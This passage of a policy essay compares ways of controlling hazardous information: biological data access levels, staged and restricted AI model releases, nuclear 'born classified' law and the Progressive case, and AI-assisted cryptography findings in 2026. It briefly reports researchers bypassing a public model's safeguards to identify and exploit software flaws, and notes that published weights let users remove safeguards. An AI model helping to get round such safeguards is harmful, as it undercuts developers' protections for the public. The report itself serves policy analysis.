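Other researchers want to intervene before anyone trains the AI tools. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for data about pathogens. The higher levels are for data that could teach an AI system especially dangerous skills, such as predicting which changes would make a virus spread more easily. A model has difficulty learning what its training data leave out, so controlling a small amount of data might make many future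 models safer, including those whose developers take no precautions.

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework for treating biological data much as hospitals treat sensitive health records. The framework would keep most of the data open and restrict only the small portion that materially increases the potential for misuse.

A narrow band can still contain what people most need in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a sympathetic commentary from the University of Virginia, suggests that the levels might have restricted much of the early research on the virus. Scientists were measuring how mutations affected its ability to enter cells and escape antibodies. Those measurements helped health officials recognise dangerous variants as they appeared, but they could also help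 someone design a worse strain. During a pandemic the virus is already mutating in millions of people, so the case for openness is much stronger than for a virus that exists only in a freezer. A grading system therefore needs someone who can lower a level within days.

It also has little effect on data that are already public. Laboratories would have to agree on the levels before they produced new data, and a single country that published everything would weaken the system for every other country.

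### Two early decisions in AI

AI researchers faced these choices while their systems were still fairly harmless. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually fluent text, and said it would not release the full version because people might use it to produce fake news or spam. It published a small version first and larger ones in May and August. Critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get attention. In August two computer science graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full model, which they said anyone could have built for about $50,000. OpenAI published the original in November and reported no strong evidence of misuse.

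Even the worst plausible misuse of GPT-2 fell far short of a catastrophe. OpenAI presented the staged release partly as practice for later models that might be more dangerous. It was useful practice because it showed that outsiders with a description of the method and some money could copy a withheld model within about six months, without stealing anything.

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small California nonprofit that worked on the theory of safe AI, announced that it would keep its results internal unless it specifically decided to release them. MIRI feared that insights into making AI safe might also help people build powerful AI sooner. It also wanted its researchers to think freely, without asking at every step whether an idea was safe to share.

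MIRI imposed this presumption of secrecy on itself. Outsiders could not correct mistakes in the work or build on it, and donors had to judge it largely on trust. In 2020 MIRI said its main new line of research had fallen well short of its hopes. The research might have failed even if it had been open, but the secrecy makes it hard for others to learn from the failure.

### Withholding a finding and withholding a model

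MIRI withheld findings and OpenAI withheld a model. Anyone who reads a finding keeps that knowledge. But a company can let people use a model without giving them a copy, by running it on its own computers and sending back the answers. It can then record requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. Managed access is therefore much easier to reverse for a model than for the sequence of a virus.

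This advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then run the model privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

Withholding a model also sacrifices more benefits than withholding a paper, because the same model that could help attack computer networks might also help with tax returns and cancer research. Developers do not know everything a model can do and cannot simply remove the dangerous parts, as an editor could cut a paragraph from a paper. Companies instead use classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. Classifiers block some harmless requests and answers and miss some harmful ones.

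A restricted model can also produce many new findings to withhold. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 organisations with early access to its Claude Mythos model had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in software within about two months. Someone then had to decide, for each flaw, whom to tell and when.

### Restricted models in 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable 5.2 is available to all users and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2. When the safeguards flag a Fable user's question, an older, less capable model usually answers it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

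Security workers apply through a scheme with three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks, studying malicious software, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit; an individual's access covers one person | Two days |
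| Red Team | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are running late |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual must show a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph. A testing company must provide evidence such as a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw, and must state that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices. Anthropic forbids certain uses at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, and normally keeps records of what people ask. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A refused applicant may apply again after seven days.

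The checks can be quick. The security website AppSec Santa (2026) describes how an earlier version of the scheme blocked a researcher in the morning and approved them the same afternoon.

OpenAI divided access in a similar way in September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model broadly but planned to give its most advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a group of testers and then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

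A government can overrule a company's decision about who gets access. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two earlier Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to suspend both worldwide. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the public model identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. The government first let some American operators of critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls 19 days after imposing them. Anthropic added a classifier that it said blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless programming requests. The government also helps Anthropic review every application for the Specialized level.

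### Commercial motives

When a company restricts a product because it is dangerous, it also signals that the product is powerful. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos. A security firm that gets access may gain an advantage over its rivals, so the AI company can influence which firms succeed. Axios concludes that selective access gives Anthropic and OpenAI "the best of both worlds", since they can look responsible and still sell the model. In 2020, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, without publishing the model. It openly gave both safety and commercial reasons, saying that the arrangement would make misuse easier to stop and help pay for its research.

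Anthropic's prices do not fit the simplest form of the accusation, that companies restrict models to charge more for them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the restricted model costs the same as Fable 5.2. Anthropic also forgoes sales to everyone it turns away. OpenAI's change of policy is some further evidence against the accusation. Neowin reported that in spring 2026 OpenAI was offering its own cybersecurity model to thousands of developers while Anthropic kept Mythos to a select few. By the end of April OpenAI had restricted that model to verified defenders, although, according to a TechCrunch headline quoted by AppSec Santa, it had criticised Anthropic for doing much the same. OpenAI gave up a selling point, so it probably thought the danger was real, but it may also have noticed that restricted access was good for business.

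Commercial pressure can also make a company too open. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later it released Fable 5 with safeguards it considered sufficient, and the Amazon researchers soon found a way around them. Anthropic replied that their technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Anthropic set the safeguards conservatively and that they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

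Customers still complained about refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that the next version interrupted medical and biological questions 85% less often. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, which gave them reason to impress investors with their growth and to reassure governments about the risks. Customers cannot tell from the drop in refusals whether the classifiers became more accurate or the developer accepted more risk.

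A company can profit from a sensible precaution, so its motives are a poor guide to whether a restriction is justified. Better tests are whether the company can name the likely misuse, as Navaie proposed for research papers, and whether anyone independent can inspect what it holds back.

### The people left out

Gatekeepers tend to trust people they already know. In September 2026, according to R&D World, Anthropic's programme for life scientists was open by invitation to selected American organisations, though organisations could apply by November. A small security firm in Nairobi could meet the written criteria for Red Team access, but it would need to have been registered as a business for at least a year, have two professionally certified testers and provide documents from recent clients. A large American bank probably has equivalent evidence on file. For the Specialized level, a power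 company outside the United States must also satisfy a foreign government.

Even well-connected foreign users can lose access suddenly. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that the June export controls cut off ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, while the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept access to an early version. Anthropic could not have promised ENISA continued access, because a developer can offer foreigners only what its own government allows.

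Anthropic replies that it is widening access as fast as it safely can. In June it extended Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that maintain critical software, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for people who secure open-source software, which anyone may use. People without access also benefit when someone else repairs a program they rely on. For example, a hospital in Malawi can install a safer version of its operating system without having access to Mythos. But it gets no such help with software that a local company wrote unless that company has access too.

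The same reply is weaker in biology. Scientists in poorer countries often collect the samples that others use to learn about a new disease, and they may stop sharing them if they can't use the resulting data or tools. The NSABB's majority had a similar worry about flu in 2012. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* calls for transparent criteria that gatekeepers apply consistently. Refused applicants could then see what was missing, but those from countries with few accredited institutions might still have no way to supply it.

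### Leaks and imitators

Each additional person with access to a restricted model or a manuscript makes a leak more likely. A company can close a stolen account once it notices the theft, which may limit the harm, but it can't recall stolen model weights. A leaked virus sequence can't be recalled either, which is a reason to give far fewer people access to hazardous biological data than to a restricted model.

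Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will eventually need the strongest cybersecurity tools. A group that large will almost certainly include some criminals and careless people. Managed access can no longer keep the tools secret at that scale, but it can still help the company trace and stop misuse.

The restriction may end sooner if other companies build equally capable models. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards. Once one of those companies publishes its model's weights, anyone can get the capabilities that Anthropic and OpenAI withhold.

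The developers do not claim that they can prevent this. They argue that restricted access gives defenders a head start, but as with the trusted group in the earlier example, its value depends on how they use it. Suppose the Glasswing partners can repair 1,000 of their 10,000 flaws a month. If an unrestricted rival model appears after a year, they will have finished two months earlier. If it appears after six months, 4,000 flaws will still be open, and attackers will have a tool for finding them. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them, so hiring more people to write and install patches might do more good than giving more people the model.

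A head start is less useful against a biological threat because defences take longer to build. If an openly available model could help a novice make a pandemic virus, a six-month delay would help only if governments used it to tighten DNA screening, stockpile protective equipment and watch for outbreaks.

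## What governments may forbid: nuclear secrecy and the law

AI companies and journals can withhold only information they hold themselves, but a government can also forbid others from publishing what they know. The US government claims unusually wide power to do this for nuclear weapons, because American law can make information about them secret even if a private citizen works it out independently.

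### Secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a category called restricted data. It covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear materials they need, and generating energy from those materials. Restricted data is called "born classified" because its subject alone makes it secret until the government releases it, even if no official has stamped a document or judged the idea dangerous. Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, studied the idea for the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). He found that the Atomic Energy Commission applied it even to information generated "in the mind of a private citizen working in his own home".

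The first draft of the Act, in December 1945, called for "free dissemination of basic scientific information". After news broke early in 1946 of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada, the senators gave up trying to separate basic science from technical detail. They changed the title of one section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and adopted what amounts to a presumption of secrecy. In their report, they conceded that other nations would discover these "secrets of nature" and that the protection "grows weaker day by day".

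Congress never made clear whether the law covered private work. In 1947 the Attorney General saw "considerable indication" that it did, but suggested an amendment to settle the matter, and Congress did not act on it. The question rarely came up for decades, because nearly everyone who worked on the subject did so for the government or under an agreement with it.

The law also has gaps. Energy Department officials told the House Committee on Government Operations that no statute forbids merely possessing restricted data. The offence is disclosing it with reason to believe that this will injure the United States or give another country an advantage. The committee also concluded that the government cannot make private citizens submit their work for clearance.

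### Classification, patents and the 1985 directive

In ordinary classification, an authorised official must decide that releasing particular information would damage national security. The presidential order in force in 1980 barred officials from classifying the results of private research that used no classified information, unless the government first acquired a property interest in those results.

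Patent secrecy orders apply to private inventors. If the head of an interested agency thinks that disclosing an invention would be "detrimental to national security", the patent commissioner must issue a secrecy order, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). In 1950 a Navy lawyer explained why the Navy wanted this power over a paint it already used openly on ships. He said he could give anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to copy it within a reasonable time, but a patent application was "a book which tells the complete story".

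The safeguards that Congress added in 1951 were weak in practice. Congress suspended the yearly expiry of orders during the national emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950. The suspension lasted until March 1979, so an order could stand for 27 years without review. By 1980 no court had ever examined whether an order was appropriate. The House Committee on Government Operations called the inventor's right to compensation "more illusory than real". It had heard of only 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders requested.

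The system is still growing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. But an order applies only to someone who seeks a patent, so an inventor who publishes without applying for one never comes before the patent office.

University science has more protection. In *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), President Reagan directed that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the work, and it must consider doing so before awarding the grant. The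 directive followed a National Academy of Sciences study that found the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of American technology, but that open university research had contributed little.

The directive applies only to federally funded research, and it allows restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". The Atomic Energy Act is such a statute, so the directive does not protect a professor who works out something about bomb design. Stanford University's staff guide *Fundamental Research* (2021, updated 2025) still relies on the directive's definition.

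### The *Progressive* case

The first serious test of the Atomic Energy Act against a private writer came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little training in physics, wanted to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021) describes how Morland interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had worked out the bomb's key idea with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam in 1951. Morland called himself "an amateur atom spy", according to The Christian Science Monitor, but the government never argued that he had seen classified documents.

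*The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to print Howard Morland's article to show that official secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security. On 27 February its managing editor sent the Energy Department a copy of the article and asked it to check its technical accuracy. Officials replied that the article contained restricted data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government went to court.

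American courts start from a heavy presumption against prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. But in 1931 it had accepted that a government might stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) thought the technical parts of Morland's article were comparable to troop movements.

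He reached this view by comparing two possible mistakes. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly ruling against the government might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He first offered to appoint five mediators with security clearances: two weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge. He did not get both sides to agree, and he issued an injunction on 26 March. As far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

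The order bound the magazine but not its readers. Its editor, Erwin Knoll, told Minnesota Public Radio (1979) that he could not confirm or deny what other people had published. The *Milwaukee Sentinel* sent a reporter to look for the secret in public libraries. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote his own account in a letter to a senator, and copies reached several newspapers. The government obtained an order against a student paper in Berkeley, but on 16 September the *Press Connection*, a Madison newspaper, printed Hansen's letter in full. The next day the Justice Department gave up both cases, as The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

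The government prosecuted nobody. A settlement in September 1980 released about 95% of the secret court papers and left the defendants with legal expenses of about $250,000. No higher court reviewed Warren's decision, so its value as a precedent is unclear.

A letter to a newspaper editor, *Does Censorship Make Us Safer?*, points out that there is no evidence that anyone built a bomb because of the article. This is only weak reassurance, because a government that had used the article would have had no reason to say so.

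### The judge's argument

Warren's reasoning depends on several claims: that the article revealed something new, that this would help another country, that only one of the two mistakes was irreversible, and that the public did not need the details. It also depends on his unexamined assumption that an injunction would keep the details secret.

The experts disagreed about how much was new. Hans Bethe, a physicist who helped design the first atomic bombs, swore that he did not believe scientists outside government weapons programmes knew these concepts. Other experts, quoted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, thought an independent panel might well conclude that many competent scientists could work them out from public sources. Warren answered that it takes skill to choose and combine scattered facts, so the combination can be new even if the parts are public. This is right in general,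 but Morland had little skill in physics, and a government able to build a hydrogen bomb could have put much better people on the problem. Most readers probably learned something new from the article, but such a government probably would have learned little that it could not have found out itself.

Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid some dead ends. He noted that only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American explosion, and took this as evidence that the ideas were hard to find. But a country also needs the industry, the materials and the wish to build one, so this is weak evidence. His language also became more certain without new evidence. He wrote in the main opinion that the article "could possibly" help a country move faster, but in the formal findings he wrote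 that publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage". The Pentagon Papers case had suggested that a prior restraint required harm of that kind, but it is hard to see how the harm could be immediate when a hydrogen bomb takes years to develop.

Warren's opinion is most persuasive on irreversibility. People can repeal a bad law or overthrow a dictator, he wrote, but they cannot correct a mistake that costs lives. But he never estimated how likely the catastrophe was. Without an estimate, the same comparison would justify suppressing almost anything about nuclear weapons, which is a problem with arguments from extreme stakes generally. He also assumed that only publication could cost lives. Knoll believed that secrecy made the country less safe, and if Bohr was right that secrecy drives arms races, wrongful censorship can also cost lives. This objection is weaker here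 because the government wanted to remove only certain technical passages, and the magazine could have criticized the arms race without them.

Warren was mostly right that citizens can debate nuclear policy without knowing how to build the bomb. But Morland wanted to show that the secret was not really secret, and he could prove this to readers only by printing it.

The government also used its powers against criticism. Four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain that officials had themselves released classified information during the case. The government classified their letter. It declassified the letter only in March 1980, the day before a congressional hearing, although national publications had already printed it in full.

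The injunction did not keep the information secret, because anyone outside the case could still publish it, and one newspaper did. The lawsuit also confirmed that Morland was right. Officials normally refuse to comment on published descriptions of bombs, but to win in court they filed a sworn statement from the Secretary of Defense that the article "describes correctly, in general, the basic principles". Until then, a foreign weapons designer would have had little reason to trust a freelance journalist's diagrams.

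In 2015, the physicist Kenneth Ford declined to make the extensive cuts the Energy Department wanted in his history of the hydrogen bomb. The department did not try to stop the book, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015), but a *New York Times* report on the dispute still made it something of a bestseller.

Warren's comparison of mistakes is a good argument for blocking publication of a method if the method is secret and is what an attacker lacks. In this case, the evidence for both was weak, and trying to block publication drew attention to the method.

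### Free speech law outside the United States

European courts have no comparably strong presumption against prior restraint. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but lists national security among the grounds for limiting it. A limit must have a basis in law and be "necessary in a democratic society", so judges ask whether it is proportionate to the danger.

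In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights applied this test to *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former British intelligence officer. British courts had forbidden newspapers to print his allegations. The European court accepted the ban until the book came out in the United States in July 1987, but ruled that keeping it afterwards violated the Convention because the material was no longer confidential. By that reasoning, an injunction like Warren's could have been lawful at first but would have had to end once the *Press Connection* printed Hansen's letter.

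National constitutions can set stricter written limits on censorship. Under the Dutch constitution, nobody needs prior permission to publish thoughts or opinions in the press, yet the Dutch government required an export licence for Fouchier's bird flu paper. A European government may get an order against publication more easily than an American one, but the order will not bind a newspaper in another country.

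### The Nth Country Experiment

Warren assumed that secrecy about bomb design still protected something. In the 1960s the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had tested this assumption for the simpler fission bomb in the Nth Country Experiment, named for the unknown next country to acquire the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the available records. In spring 1964 the laboratory asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn later left. The design had to be "credible", and the explosion had to be large enough to affect a small country's foreign relations.

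To keep secrets from leaking to the physicists, the laboratory let them communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could reveal that they were on the right track. They chose the harder of the two wartime types of bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem. They finished in December 1966 after about three person-years of work, and a "hypothetical test" on paper followed in April 1967. The weapon would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aeroplane or a truck. Dobson recalled that James Frank, an experienced weapons designer at the laboratory, told them it would have exploded with a force "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

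The historian Alex Wellerstein doubted this story in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012). He suspected that the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most, well below the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. In the heavily censored official report, two reviewers had written that confidence in the expected size of the explosion seemed unwarranted. Records released since 2012 partly counter his doubts. Frank described the experiment as a success when he introduced secret briefings on it, and a State Department announcement called the design "workable". But the surviving text still does not show how large the explosion would have been.

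The physicists also built nothing. An appendix to their report estimated that plants to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run, and need several hundred staff. The three physicists' work cost almost nothing by comparison. Frank did not think that just any three physicists would have succeeded, since these were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The three saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without a test explosion. A country that learned the hydrogen bomb's principle from Morland would therefore still have needed to run tests, which other countries might detect.

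The experimenters needed security clearances because any weapon design they invented would be restricted data. The Energy Department still withholds the list of public sources they used. Anyone may read those sources, but the list would show which ones are useful for designing a weapon.

### Whether secrecy failed or bought time

One reading of this history is that secrecy failed because ideas leak. Three young physicists and a journalist worked out much of how to design a nuclear weapon without classified documents. The Soviet Union had a spy, Klaus Fuchs, inside the Manhattan Project, and tested its own bomb in 1949. Secrecy even gave information away, because Soviet physicists noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission. One of them, Georgy Flyorov, wrote to Stalin in 1942 urging him to build a bomb.

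The other reading is that secrecy slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, because materials and practical skill remained scarce after the ideas were out. In an interview with D’Agostino (2021) about his book *Restricted Data*, Wellerstein explained that written information is rarely enough to make a bomb. The Soviets used what Fuchs gave them to check and guide their own research, not as a blueprint. Wellerstein finds that access to written secrets usually doesn't explain why some countries got the bomb and others failed, and that cost, politics, allies and sabotage mattered more. He does not dismiss the argument that secrecy slows a country down and leaves more time for diplomacy, but he thinks evidence for it is hard to find.

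Both readings have some truth, because they fit different kinds of information. By the mid-1960s, keeping the principles of a fission bomb secret gave little protection. Protecting the methods of producing its materials was worth much more, since those methods could end the scarcity that was holding other countries back. In 1960 several American companies asked to develop the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. The Atomic Energy Commission feared that centrifuges would allow small, easily hidden plants. But companies in western Europe were already working on them, so the Commission did not think it could simply refuse. It considered giving the American companies access if they followed its security rules. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had worked for a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan. Pakistan later built nuclear weapons, though even with the designs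 it needed foreign components and years of work.

Secrecy may have gained time, but it also did harm. Wellerstein describes an official who considers releasing one technical fact, sees a modest benefit and a remote but terrible risk, and sensibly decides to wait. Thousands of such decisions produce an enormous mass of secrets, most of them trivial. He once received two copies of the same classification guide in which different reviewers had blacked out different words. By combining them he could sometimes read the whole text, which was usually dull. He thinks the larger harm is that people came to see nuclear weapons as a subject they could not discuss. He believes this helped the American stockpile grow far beyond what most citizens realised.

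In the 1990s officials consulted a wider group, including historians and people who lived near weapons plants. Wellerstein thinks this could make decisions less arbitrary, but he sees no complete solution to the problem that explaining a danger can reveal it.

### What biology and software lack

Nuclear secrecy worked as well as it did partly because of conditions that are mostly missing in other fields.

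| | Nuclear weapons | Biology | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the work | Almost always a state | States, charities and companies | Mostly companies, and people in their spare time |
| What an attacker needs besides information | Rare materials and large plants | Laboratory skill, and supplies that many ordinary laboratories use | Often just a computer |
| Who has the expertise | A small group, mostly with clearances | Researchers in nearly every country | Millions of people |
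| How hard it is to make more copies | Each weapon needs more rare material | A virus can multiply by itself | A copy costs almost nothing |

Because governments paid for nuclear work, they could write secrecy into contracts and rarely had to silence people outside those contracts. When information did leak, they could still watch for the materials and plants needed to build a weapon.

A law that made dangerous biology secret from the moment of discovery would have to cover facts that doctors and vaccine makers use every day, and would silence many people who had never agreed to keep secrets. Laboratory skill and made-to-order DNA are still somewhat scarce, so a government would do better to control DNA orders than to try to keep the underlying science secret.

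Software has even less of this protection. Wellerstein points out that the code of a computer virus is already the finished technology, so anyone who has the code has a working weapon. The largest AI models are a partial exception, because training one takes scarce chips and a lot of money, but running a stolen model takes far less of both.

Wellerstein warns people now debating secrecy in virology and AI that secrecy systems are easier to create than to undo (his contribution to Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023, *Roundtable Review 15-11*). He told D'Agostino that about three people probably drafted the clause on restricted data, which has been law for eighty years.

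## Who decides when private researchers find the weakness: cryptography from the 1970s to 2026

Broken encryption would harm a whole society at once. Thieves could empty bank accounts, spies could read medical and military records, and nobody could be sure that a software update came from its maker. This harm would fall far short of human extinction, but the history of cryptography is relevant to who should control hazardous information because individual researchers, companies and the state have each claimed the right to control it.

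Most encryption on the internet relies on a mathematical problem that is easy to set and hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product if they are large enough. The widely used RSA system depends on that difficulty. Anyone who found a fast method would have found a weakness in everything that uses RSA, and the method might fit in a few pages.

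### The first dispute, 1977 to 1989

Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all serious work on codes. In the United States this was the job of the National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign communications and protects American ones. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised one such system, RSA, the next year.

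In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the engineers' professional society, to warn that cryptography papers at its conferences might violate arms export regulations. He wrote as a private member, but reporters found he worked for the NSA. The agency denied it had prompted him. MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper for some months while its lawyers considered the risk. Stanford's lawyers were less sure they could protect students than professors, so Hellman presented his students' papers himself. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using the regulations to stop scientists from publishing their own ideas would be an unconstitutional prior restraint.

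The government could still use patent law to keep inventions secret. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on an encryption device he was trying to patent. His university protested, newspapers covered the case, and the Patent Office lifted the order within about two months.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then turned to persuasion. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education, a universities' association, recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the agency for review before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse and still publish. Davida, who sat on the group, wrote a minority report against the plan.

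Some authors sent their papers, and the agency seldom objected. But the plan covered only people who chose to take part. In 1989 Xerox submitted new cipher designs by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and the agency asked the company not to publish them. The programmer John Gilmore got a copy from one of the reviewers and posted it on the internet. Voluntary review gradually fell out of use.

### The lattice papers of November 2026

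A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and the other main public-key systems, so the US standards agency, NIST, has adopted replacements called ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Their security relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. About 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

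In November 2026 Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers lattice results that an internal version of its Claude model had found. A new panel of specialists, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, also studied the results before publication. Rumours spread for two weeks, including false claims that someone had broken RSA. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted that he had seen a "very significant" result but that it did not concern RSA.

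The review group added to the rumours by announcing itself. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, describes a cryptic social media post that led readers to the group's website, which had a list of eminent cryptographers and a promise of a statement. Many took this as a sign of catastrophe. The announcement was an attention hazard even though there was no secret behind it that could do immediate harm.

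Anthropic published four papers on 30 November. Three support the security of lattice systems. The fourth describes a quantum attack on the new standards, but the review group calculated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations to break even their weakest version. That number is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The group found no new attack for ordinary computers. It expected researchers to make the quantum attack more efficient but left open whether it could ever become practical. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards and to combine systems based on different kinds of mathematics, so that one discovery could not defeat them all.

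Knodel praises the group and concludes that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. The technical side of the disclosure went well, since independent specialists had the full results and could immediately say how serious the results were. The group could probably have avoided much of the alarm by publishing its first statement with the papers instead of promising a statement beforehand. A standing panel that regularly reported on minor findings would also attract less notice when it met.

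### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

Just after the rumours faded, the government announced a more serious problem. On 2 December the White House's cyber director, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint statement on advances in cryptography (NSA, *News & Highlights*, 2026). The NSA called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography and cited undisclosed discoveries by AI companies. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, endorsed the government's advice the same day (OpenAI, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*).

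Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. They did not affect NIST's new standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers, and posed no immediate threat to the public.

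The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and published neither their methods nor the exact dates of discovery. They also moved up the replacement of their own encryption, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

They did not identify the weak cryptography. *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, an essay by an academic cryptographer (Grubbs, 2026), reports that *The New York Times* had named elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern by 7 December. The general location of the problem therefore stayed out of the press for only five days after the government's warning.

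### The reported pauses and proposed rules

The companies and agencies issued those statements under their own names, but most of what is known about the government's role behind the scenes comes from reporters and anonymous sources.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the laboratories and the government had been talking since the summer. The laboratories had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal it. VandeHei could not tell whether all the laboratories had agreed.

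Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to a 6 December story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. If so, the pause did not prevent Anthropic from publishing the lattice papers. Other outlets had already reported the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic but not the one at Google, as Constantin (2026) points out in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*.

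The same sources said that the NSA was considering three further measures: security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses with AI, and giving the agency the first look at any significant finding. The NSA had shared the proposals with the companies. Reuters could not establish whether they would become formal requirements, who would enforce them, or how widely they would apply. One source said that the government might classify the work of some foreign cryptographers, who would then be unable to read their own work.

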